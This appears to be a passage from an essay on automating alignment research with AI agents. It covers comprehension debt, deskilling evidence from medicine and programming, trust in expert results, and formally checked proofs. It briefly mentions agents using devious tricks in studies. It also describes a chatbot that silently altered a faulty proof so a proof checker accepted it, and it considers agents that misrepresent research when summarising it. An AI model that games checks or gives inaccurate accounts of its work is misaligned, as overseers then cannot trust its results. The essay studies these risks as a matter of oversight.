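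Much of the method for producing explanations is also still unfinished. Bengio and colleagues specify what separating claims from facts must achieve, but don't provide a complete algorithm for it. They present their assumptions about language as premises that developers should test in any real system, for example by checking whether its answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a question. Such tests would show whether the system uses words consistently, which a good explanation requires, but not whether a reader understands the explanation.

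LawZero's research page includes an experiment on existing language models. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could identify it easily, often with perfect accuracy. This is mildly encouraging evidence that models can report on their own workings, but noticing a disturbance falls far short of explaining a prediction.

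The page lists no test in which people used a predictor to understand an alignment question. The full Scientist AI system doesn't seem ready for one. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources and described them as essential for training and evaluating the system's core components at scale.

Researchers could start with the simpler short-term plan in the 2025 proposal, which is to fine-tune existing language models to estimate risks and give short explanations. One group of alignment researchers could receive only the probabilities from such a model, while another also received the explanations and could ask questions. The experimenters would then take the model away and ask both groups to predict the results of new training methods. They should include some explanations they know are wrong, to see whether asking questions helps people reject them.

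## What is comprehension debt, and how fast could it grow?

Under either plan, a person can accept a result in a minute but may need half a day to understand it. People who keep accepting results faster than they understand them build up what software developers call comprehension debt. In alignment research, this debt consists of the results that people rely on but do not understand.

### From messy code to missing knowledge

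In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty programming to borrowing money. A team that releases immature code saves time now and loses it later. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025) describes the "principal" of this technical debt as the work needed to modernise the code, and the "interest" as the extra trouble the code causes until someone does that work.

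Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, applied the debt metaphor to understanding in a September 2025 blog post. Ahmad (2026) credits him with the term in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*. Gorman argued that AI tools write code so quickly that understanding it becomes the slow part, and teams have to catch up later when they want to fix or change something. Six months later, Osmani (2026) defined the debt in *Comprehension Debt* as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person really understands.

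Comprehension debt is a gap in what a team knows about its code, so people can't find it by inspecting the code, as they can with technical debt. Ahmad points out that a program can be well written and pass every test while its developers find it hard to understand. Osmani adds that technical debt constantly annoys people, for example through slow builds, whereas comprehension debt gives them false confidence.

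Comprehension debt starts to cause trouble when someone has to change the code. Ahmad studied 621 diary entries by 207 students who were building an app in teams. One student's code worked well until it needed changes, and the student then struggled to follow even its simplest syntax. Osmani retells a similar case from the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey, in which a student team could, by week seven, no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could explain why they had designed the program the way they had.

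In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that a program's real content is the theory in its programmers' heads, and that the code and documents are by-products. A programmer who has the theory can explain why each part is the way it is and how to change the program to meet users' new needs. In one of Naur's cases, a group of programmers set out to extend a compiler (software that translates code into a form a computer can run) written by another group. They had the full code, long notes on its design and advice from the original group, but they still proposed additions that would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simpler additions. Naur concluded that a program dies when the people who hold its theory disperse, even if it keeps running.

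On this view, a technique could already be dead when an agent delivers it, because no person ever held its theory. The agent may have had something like a theory while it worked, but the agents in Anthropic's August study started a fresh session for every new method. Chen and colleagues gave each agent a memory file of what it had tried and how it had scored. Anything else an agent understood survived only in its mini-papers and code, and Naur thought documents could not carry a theory. His claim seems too strong for a technique as simple as the 2023 sycophancy training, which a competent stranger can mostly reconstruct from a few pages. It is more plausible for a large body of results that depend on one another.

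### A simple model of the debt

Let *R* be the number of results that people rely on, and *U* the number of those that somebody understands. The debt is

*D* = *R* − *U*.

If people start relying on *r* results a week and come to understand *u* of them, the debt grows by *r* − *u* results a week. The principal is the time it would take to understand the remaining results. Interest builds up when later work relies on a result nobody can explain, because that work becomes harder to understand and may repeat any mistake in that result.

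This model is too simple because it counts every result equally. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) notes that one opaque but critical component can create high debt, while someone who uses AI heavily can keep debt low by checking and explaining what it produces.

Each search in the August study produced roughly 150 scored methods in at most 48 hours. Suppose a researcher needs one hour to understand a method from its mini-paper. In two eight-hour days she could read 16 methods, leaving about 134 unread. To keep up, she would have to finish one every 6.4 minutes. The agents wrote 1,601 methods in all, which would take her about 40 working weeks to read.

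An hour is probably enough to understand what a method does, but it may not be enough to tell where the method would fail. The reviewers who graded agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues needed days for each paper. If our researcher needed one day for each of the 150 methods, she would finish two.

A company also has a financial reason to leave the methods unread. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour in model usage, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the processors that train the models. Paying people to spend an hour reading each of the 150 methods would cost $22,500.

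### Ten methods or 1,601?

These numbers overstate the problem, because the agents tried most of the methods and moved on, and nobody relies on them. A developer would want the best method for each of the ten behaviours, so *R* is about ten, and one person could read all ten in ten hours. By this count, the debt from the August study is small, and a team could clear it in two days.

Today's problem is manageable if developers adopt only the ten winning methods and somebody reads them properly. But the discarded methods still matter for understanding the winners, because a close variant that failed is some of the best evidence about where a technique stops working, and someone who reads only the winners won't see it.

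The count also changes once agents build on one another's work. Agents in the August study already did this within a search by posting results and code to a shared forum, where others could extend them. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a search for methods against sycophancy, the best result fell from 23.3% of the gap to 17.1%, though with one run per condition this is only suggestive. Parts of a winning method's design may therefore come from several earlier methods. Its mini-paper describes the whole mechanism, but an agent may have kept some part only because it raised the score in another agent's experiment.

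Suppose that to understand a method you also have to understand two earlier ones, each of which depends on two more. If nobody has read any of them and none of them overlap, the reading grows quickly:

| Layers of unread earlier work | Methods to read per result | Hours for ten results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 |
| 2 | 7 | 70 |
| 3 | 15 | 150 |
| 4 | 31 | 310 |

Real methods share ancestors, so the total would grow more slowly than this. A team that had read each layer when it appeared would need only ten hours for the next one. Only a team that has fallen behind needs the extra hours, which are the interest on its comprehension debt.

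*R* could also grow because of how developers use the results. Bowkis and colleagues expect overall safety assessments based on agents' research to cite much more evidence than those based on human research. A developer who approves a system based on 300 experiments relies on all 300, including those that produced no method worth using.

### What happened when a company doubled its output

Software companies have already had to absorb this kind of increase. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January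 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more pull requests without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

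The usual measures of quality barely changed. The company merged almost as large a share of pull requests as before, and the share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the lost human reviews had been catching many serious faults, developers should have had more changes to revert. Perhaps many of those reviews were adding little. But revert rates miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues also warn that growth in the total number of pull requests can hide an increase in reverts. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but the number of all pull requests rose faster.

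Flat revert rates show even less about understanding. A team can keep a change because it works, even if nobody can explain it. The fall in comments doesn't prove that understanding fell either, since a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have fully understood it. A flat revert rate would be even less reassuring in alignment research. People usually complain about faulty software, but a misleading safety result might give nobody a reason to revert anything until the system had a real opportunity to do harm.

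Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied projects from 224 organisations that develop AI and found that the number of human review comments per line of code fell by roughly half between early 2024 and mid-2026. Part of this fall comes from growth in the amount of code, since the same number of comments spread over twice as much code would halve the rate. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than pull requests from humans. A study by He and colleagues also found slightly more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable human-written ones. Reviewers seem to have too much AI-written code to review, rather than taking it less seriously.

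Unlike these studies, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested what people understood. Thirty-five people each wrote one short program by hand and another with help from a chatbot, without being told that a test would follow. An experimenter then planted errors in both programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, they found 11% more errors in the code they had written by hand and finished 20% faster.

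That gap is modest, and only 36% of the participants said they understood their own code better. But the programs were tiny, and the test came soon afterwards. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. All the participants had at least written the prompts and put the code in place. People do less than that when an agent invents a method overnight.

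Some teams manage without understanding the code at all. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes asking an AI to fix a bug because people can't follow the code, then running tests to check that everything still works. As the study notes, this avoids the comprehension debt without reducing it. It may be a sensible way to run ordinary software for a long time. It works because tests can show whether the fix succeeded, but nobody can run such a test for the hardest alignment questions.

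### Having agents compress the research

To reduce the amount of reading, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically turn a large body of research into a few completely new papers that are as informative as possible about the original findings. They call this "compactification" and propose to score it as follows.

1. One agent studies the original papers and writes the new ones.
2. A separate agent reads only the new papers.
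3. The second agent predicts the conclusions of the original papers.
4. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the score. Developers could train the first agent to raise this score.

If five new papers could replace 150, our researcher could spend three hours on each and finish within two days. The overall safety assessment would also rest on fewer pieces of evidence, making it easier to see where they share assumptions. The score is better than a judge's opinion of whether a summary reads well, because a well-written paper that omits important findings should lead to bad predictions.

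But a bad paper could still get a high score. The second agent might predict well from a text that people find unreadable, so developers would also need to test human readers, or a small model in their place. The score also measures agreement with the original conclusions, whether or not those are true. If all 150 papers rely on the same faulty honesty test, even a perfect compression of them will repeat the resulting errors.

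The most important result can also get lost in an average. Suppose 149 of the papers conclude that a system behaves well and one finds that it deceives its users in some unusual situation. If a compression led the second agent to predict good behaviour every time, the agent would be right in 99.3% of cases. Developers could give surprising or dangerous results more weight, but someone has to decide which results those are.

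So people would have to trust the agent to decide what is important. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about a simpler option, in which an agent picks the key papers for people to read. Compactification adds a check, but it also makes the reader rely on the agent's own account of the evidence. The researcher could spend some of her time reading a random sample of the original papers. If the new papers misrepresent 5% of the originals, a sample of 16 has about a 56% chance of including at least one misrepresented paper. If only one of the 150 papers matters, the same sample has about an 11% chance of including it. She would still have to recognise the problem when she read the paper.

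### Keeping the debt small

The predictor plan limits the debt more directly. A person has to reason her way to each conclusion, so results can't get far ahead of understanding. But this is slow. At half a day for each answer, she would reach four conclusions in the two days that agents need to test 150 methods, which brings back Carlsmith's worry about scarce human labour.

Human reasoning limits the debt here, but using a predictor doesn't guarantee that people do that reasoning. A team that simply adopts the predictor's top-rated variants can build up debt as fast as a team that uses agents.

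A team could adopt a similar limit by letting its agents search at full speed but using only methods that somebody has understood. To enforce this, Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work and ask the people responsible to explain them, at short notice and without help from an AI. If nobody could, the company would have to pause any release that depended on that work. A small random sample can detect a widespread problem. If a fraction *f* of the work would fail an audit, *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure.

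Bodkin and colleagues have not tried this, and their standard seems too low for alignment techniques. It requires people to understand a project's design and code thoroughly, but not to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what is normal in the industry. That is reasonable for most engineering, but with an alignment technique, people most need to know why it changes the model's behaviour. A team could pass an audit on Overlap Density by explaining each of its four marks and how the code combines them, without knowing why examples in crowded regions should make better training data.

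Under a stricter standard, such a limit would cause little delay today, because reading ten winning methods takes a day or two. The delay would grow as agents' methods built on more layers of earlier work, and companies would then be more tempted to drop the limit. Some researchers already seem to have stopped reading. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says that he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work done by models.

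## Would alignment researchers lose the skill to judge?

Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that used to train it. Every way of limiting comprehension debt assumes that somebody could understand the results if they tried, and deskilling could make that assumption false. It is also harder to reverse than a loss of will, because a researcher who has only lost the will to read a model's code can start again at any time.

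An experienced researcher may get worse at a skill she no longer uses, while a newcomer may never learn it. Her loss is probably easier to repair, because if she was once good at finding flaws in experiments, she may notice that she has become slow and start practising. A newcomer has no earlier skill to compare with, and eventually there may be no experienced colleagues left to tell him what he is missing.

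### More skill and less practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described both losses in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a person watches, ready to take over. An experienced operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become a beginner again.

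The operator also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest. If the readings then look strange, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own correction. So he needs more skill than the people who used to run the plant by hand, but gets less practice.

Bainbridge thought the same applies to knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing whether they work. They remember little of what they are taught in a classroom without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

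Watching the computer is no easier. Even highly motivated people can concentrate for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And the person who must decide whether the computer's decisions are acceptable has what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

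Some of this doesn't carry over to alignment research. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a researcher can spend a week on a suspicious result, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time. Her point about knowledge carries over better. A researcher who supervises agents would leave most of their work alone and step in when a result looked wrong. She would then need to know how such experiments usually go, which she used to learn by running them.

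### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

Medicine offers a direct test of the first loss. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. They used the tool on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the tool was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards, a fall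 of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the fall. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, although the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors might look less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took. The centres with the highest detection rates fell the most, which would be expected if those rates were partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

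Even if AI did cause the fall, doctors with decades of experience probably did not forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to such a tool become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be closer to a loss of motivation than a loss of skill, though a missed adenoma harms the patient either way.

Two other studies found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

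| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The tool had not helped the experienced doctors, so perhaps they never relied on it much. Several of the inexperienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase.

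Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. They tested their doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The second study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), counts against this explanation. A Japanese centre had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. However, three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

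The case for a lasting loss of skill among endoscopists is therefore weak. It is more plausible that people sometimes do worse without a tool they are used to, but the evidence for this is also mixed.

### Why the predictor plan is not exempt

The endoscopy tool marks possible growths on the screen and leaves the decision and any removal to the doctor, so it resembles a predictor more than an agent. If the Polish result is right, people can keep making every decision and still get worse at the job. The tool had been helping the doctors spot growths, and they spotted fewer without it.

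A predictor would take over some of the noticing in alignment research. In the earlier worked example, the researcher designed a good test herself, but the theory she tested came from the predictor. If a predictor always supplies the rival explanations, she will get plenty of practice choosing between them but little practice coming up with her own.

The comparison is imperfect because a doctor can't ask the endoscopy tool why it marked one spot and ignored another, whereas questioning is central to the predictor plan. Perhaps people who ask for explanations keep learning. An experiment with programmers gives some evidence about this.

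### Learning a new library with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied the second loss, the failure to acquire a skill, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could also ask a chatbot that would write the complete solution on request. All participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

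The group with AI scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the trial took place. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the effect is fairly large. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code and smallest on questions about reading it. Although both groups had seen working Trio code, people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI) and had to fix them on their own. Shen and Tamkin attribute the pattern to this difference.

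More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and at every level of experience, programmers without AI scored higher on average. The second loss can therefore affect experienced people too, whenever they have to learn something new. Alignment researchers often have to, because the models and methods keep changing.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of the participants by how they had used the chatbot.

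| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
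| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who used the AI to understand the code did about as well as people without AI, but those who had it write or repair the code without asking for explanations did badly. Typing out the AI's code by hand was not noticeably better than pasting it, so the benefit seems to come from thinking about the code.

These groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them, so better programmers may simply ask better questions. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (2026) reports a similar pattern among students, with the top performers using AI to explore a problem more than the weakest did, but this is also only a correlation. In *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026), how students used AI was more clearly related to how often they submitted code than to their scores.

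The random assignment makes the overall gap more convincing than the patterns, though the quiz came within minutes of the task and gives little evidence of what people would know a year later. In a related experiment with 168 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), those who had lost access to an AI solved 76% of reading problems, against 89% for those who had never had it. The group that lost access also skipped more problems, so part of the gap may again reflect less willingness to try. By contrast, *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a code generator did not harm learning among 69 people aged ten to seventeen. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), unaided ability often stays flat or falls in experiments, depending on how people interact with the AI.

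If the patterns are real, each could occur under either plan. Someone who questions a predictor about causes and then designs her own test works like the people who asked about concepts, while someone who adopts the predictor's top-rated variant works like those who had the chatbot write everything. Someone who receives a finished method from an agent could fit either pattern, depending on whether she questions it afterwards. The predictor plan at least leaves her some work by default. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning than their chatbot was, because agents need even less human participation.

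Very good explanations could also reduce how much people learn. Bainbridge noted that people remember information better when they have had to work out what it means, and wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they didn't have to think. Users of a predictor that explains everything perfectly might likewise be well informed at the time but have learned little a month later.

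### Can people learn to judge by reviewing?

Judging alignment research takes several skills, including choosing a measure, doubting a result and noticing a confound, which is another factor that could have produced the same result. The 2023 sycophancy study required all three. For example, it involved choosing false sums as a test and noticing that a model might have learned only to skip introductions.

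Researchers have mostly learned to judge alignment research by running experiments that went wrong. The 28 researchers who competed with Anthropic's agents had each published on one of the behaviours in question. If agents run the experiments, newcomers will mainly read the results, and reading alone probably won't teach them the same skill.

One reason for doubt is that reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. If a reviewer approves a paper with a hidden confound, she usually never learns of the mistake. Bainbridge thought useful knowledge needs feedback about whether it works. The programming trial supports this, since people who had mostly seen working code were weakest at finding faults. The experts who found the flaws in agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues had spent months researching the same questions themselves.

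People can learn from finished work if they commit to a judgement before seeing the answer. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's choices learned this way, but they were already experts. Their progress shows that study can extend an existing skill, but doesn't show that a novice could acquire one this way.

None of these studies measured whether alignment researchers judge results less well after working with agents or predictors. Daniel Selsam's remark about researchers at OpenAI is one person's impression. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers, who do some of the same work as alignment researchers, reported that with AI they step through code less, read less documentation and more often lose track of what their code should do. But they said they still find and fix bugs, and solve hard problems on their own, about as often as before. If that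 is accurate, much of the practice that matters may continue.

A company might not notice if its alignment researchers weren't developing the skill to judge research. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that records of how people use AI show them applying skills they already have, but reveal much less about whether they are forming new ones. An alignment team's output could keep rising while its newest members learned very little.

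### When losing a skill does no harm

Some skills aren't worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accountants, who stopped doing raw calculations when software took over and moved on to finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies. They also expect that remembering a programming language's exact syntax will matter less. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors.

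A field can safely drop a skill when the machine is reliable and people have another way to catch its mistakes. Arithmetic meets this condition, because a second program can check the first. Finding adenomas may meet it one day, but in the Polish study doctors found them in only 25.3% of patients even with the tool switched on. That was lower than their rate before the tool arrived, though not statistically significantly. Writing the code for an experiment is closer to arithmetic, but judging alignment research is harder to give up because it is how people would find out that the machine's research was wrong.

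Researchers might also move to a higher level, as the accountants did, and design evaluations while agents invent the methods. This could work well if people design the evaluations themselves and learn when they fail. Someone who has dealt with a few tricks like those in the April study will probably design a better test next time than someone who has only read that agents can be devious. But if agents also propose the measures, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, researchers will get little practice at the higher level either.

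AI could instead teach researchers the skill. An agent can explain its method at any level of detail, as many times as needed. Chatbots already have learning modes meant to build understanding, and the two programmers who questioned the AI's code afterwards got the highest scores. But using an AI tool doesn't necessarily build skill. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gains from their endoscopy tool to last after they removed it. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the tool, but showed no clear lasting improvement.

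Teaching also works only if what the teacher says is correct. Newcomers can easily check what an agent teaches them about a Python library by running the code. But if the agent's idea of what counts as good evidence of honesty is slightly wrong, they may learn the same mistake, and then approve the agent's research with more confidence than someone who had learned nothing. Agents therefore seem much safer as teachers of statistics and programming than as the only teachers of judgement.

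### Keeping the skill alive

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. An alignment team could have each researcher regularly run a small study without agents, from choosing the measure to writing up the result. The studies needn't be original, since plenty can go wrong when repeating a known experiment on a different model. Newcomers would need more of this practice than experts, because they still have to build the skill.

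People may not stick to such a rule. In an early pilot of the programming trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin warned the next group more strictly, and about 25% still used it. These were paid participants in an online study. Researchers who want to learn may be more disciplined, but they would also have deadlines.

A cheaper exercise is to predict a result before looking at it. Someone reads an agent's description of a method, writes down the probability that it will pass a test, and only then opens the results. With a predictor, she writes down her own probability and the most likely cause of failure before asking for the machine's. This gives her the feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks, and a team can keep score with

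Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability she gave and *o* is 1 if the method passed and 0 if it failed. Lower is better. Say that five of ten methods pass. She gave five of the ten a 90% chance and the other five a 10% chance, and was wrong about one in each group. Her score is 0.17, while someone who answered 50% every time would get 0.25.

If her score worsens over a year, she may be losing her skill, or the methods may have become harder to predict. To tell these apart, the team could set aside older methods with known results and give her a few she hasn't seen each time. The team would need many more than ten predictions to see a trend.

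Bainbridge also recommended simulators, which let people practise on rare faults known to the trainer but not the trainee. The equivalent in alignment would be a collection of papers with planted flaws, some obvious and some subtle. Researchers would review them without AI, then check their reviews against a list of the flaws. Bainbridge warned that a simulator can't include faults nobody has thought of, so the training should also teach general strategies, such as asking what else could have produced a result. She also warned against planting faults in the real system to keep people alert, because they will stop trusting the system. Planted papers should therefore stay out of the team's real research.

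Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying "cognitive forcing", techniques that make a person think before accepting a machine's suggestion. A team could require reviewers to record their own objections to a paper before they see any from an AI. A form that only asks whether the reviewer has considered possible confounds would probably do little, because reviewers could complete it without thinking, just as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

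All of this takes time from people who could be supervising more agents. But Bainbridge expected that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the most spending on human training, because the work itself no longer provides any. That need will seem smallest when the agents are doing well.

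## Can a field safely rely on results nobody can check?

Even a team that maintains its skills has to take most results on trust, because nobody has time to check them all. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argued that such trust is usually rational. For example, he believed that smoking causes lung cancer without having gathered the evidence himself, because he had good reason to think that other people had.

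The same reasoning applies to claims a person could never check. Hardwig had struggled with first-year calculus and doubted he could ever follow the mathematics of relativity, but he still thought it rational to believe the physicists. If he had insisted on working everything out for himself, his beliefs would have become cruder and less reliable. And if such trust were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

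Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and building the equipment took about as much work. Many of the 99 would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. None of them could have revised the theory if the results required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does.

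But Hardwig requires a chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence, because a claim doesn't become true when people believe each other about it. A layperson can't avoid relying on trust by checking up on an expert, since the only good way to check is to ask other experts. When the best experts disagree, he thinks the layperson should suspend judgement if she can.

Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that we depend on experts but rejects Hardwig's claim that a trusting layperson has no evidence of her own. That seems right, since an expert's word is evidence to the extent that she would be less likely to give it if the claim were false. By the same reasoning, a second expert's word adds little if she would have made the same mistake as the first.

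### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

People sometimes rely on results that nobody understands. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew the main way it works until the pharmacologist John Vane discovered it in 1971. Before then, patients could tell whether a headache had gone, doctors could compare people who took the drug with people who didn't, and anyone could stop taking it.

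These substitutes for understanding have limits. Aspirin had been on sale for some eighty years when researchers linked it, in the early 1980s, to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Doctors stopped giving aspirin to most children, and the illness became much rarer. The correction worked because the harm showed up in one patient at a time and doctors could change their prescriptions quickly.

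### Proofs too long to read

Mathematicians have had to decide whether to accept proofs that no person can check in full. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that if a map needing five colours contains one of these arrangements, some smaller map also needs five. This contradicts the assumption that the first map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

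The computer work behind the proof of the four color theorem took more than 1,000 hours, and some mathematicians were uneasy that nobody could repeat it by hand. But checking by hand had also missed errors. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the theorem in 1879, and 11 years passed before Percy Heawood found the flaw in it. Confidence in the computer proof grew as other people reworked it in different ways. A second team published a simpler version in the 1990s, also using a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version that proof-checking software could verify from start to finish.

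The Kepler conjecture says that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson finished a proof in 1998, with some 300 pages of text and a lot of computer code. After years of work, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. Hales then led a project to rewrite the whole proof in a formal language, and the team completed it in 2014.

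### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Its core is small enough for experts to inspect, and anyone who doubts the result can rerun the check or write another checker. The same check works for a proof of any length, whether a human or an AI wrote it. This relaxes Hardwig's condition, because nobody has to go through all the evidence personally.

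People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. For the four colour theorem, someone has to define "neighbouring". If regions that touch at a single point counted, a pie cut into five slices would need five colours, and the theorem would be false. If a careless definition of "map" allowed only maps with four regions, the theorem would be trivially true, but the checker would still accept the proof, and only a person who read the definitions would notice the mistake.

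Someone who trusts the proof checker can confirm that a formally proved theorem is true by reading only its formal statement and definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. For example, in August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by one of its models, each with a formal proof. The document runs to 249 pages, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but states that the model generated the arguments.

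However, a formal proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. They asked the chatbot to translate the proof for Lean, a widely used proof checker. The chatbot substituted the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but a reader who took Lean's acceptance as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

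The same thing happened in a far more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, a question open for about 90 years. It released a written proof and a Lean version, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two don't match. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of its input (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on). The closest Lean estimate needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

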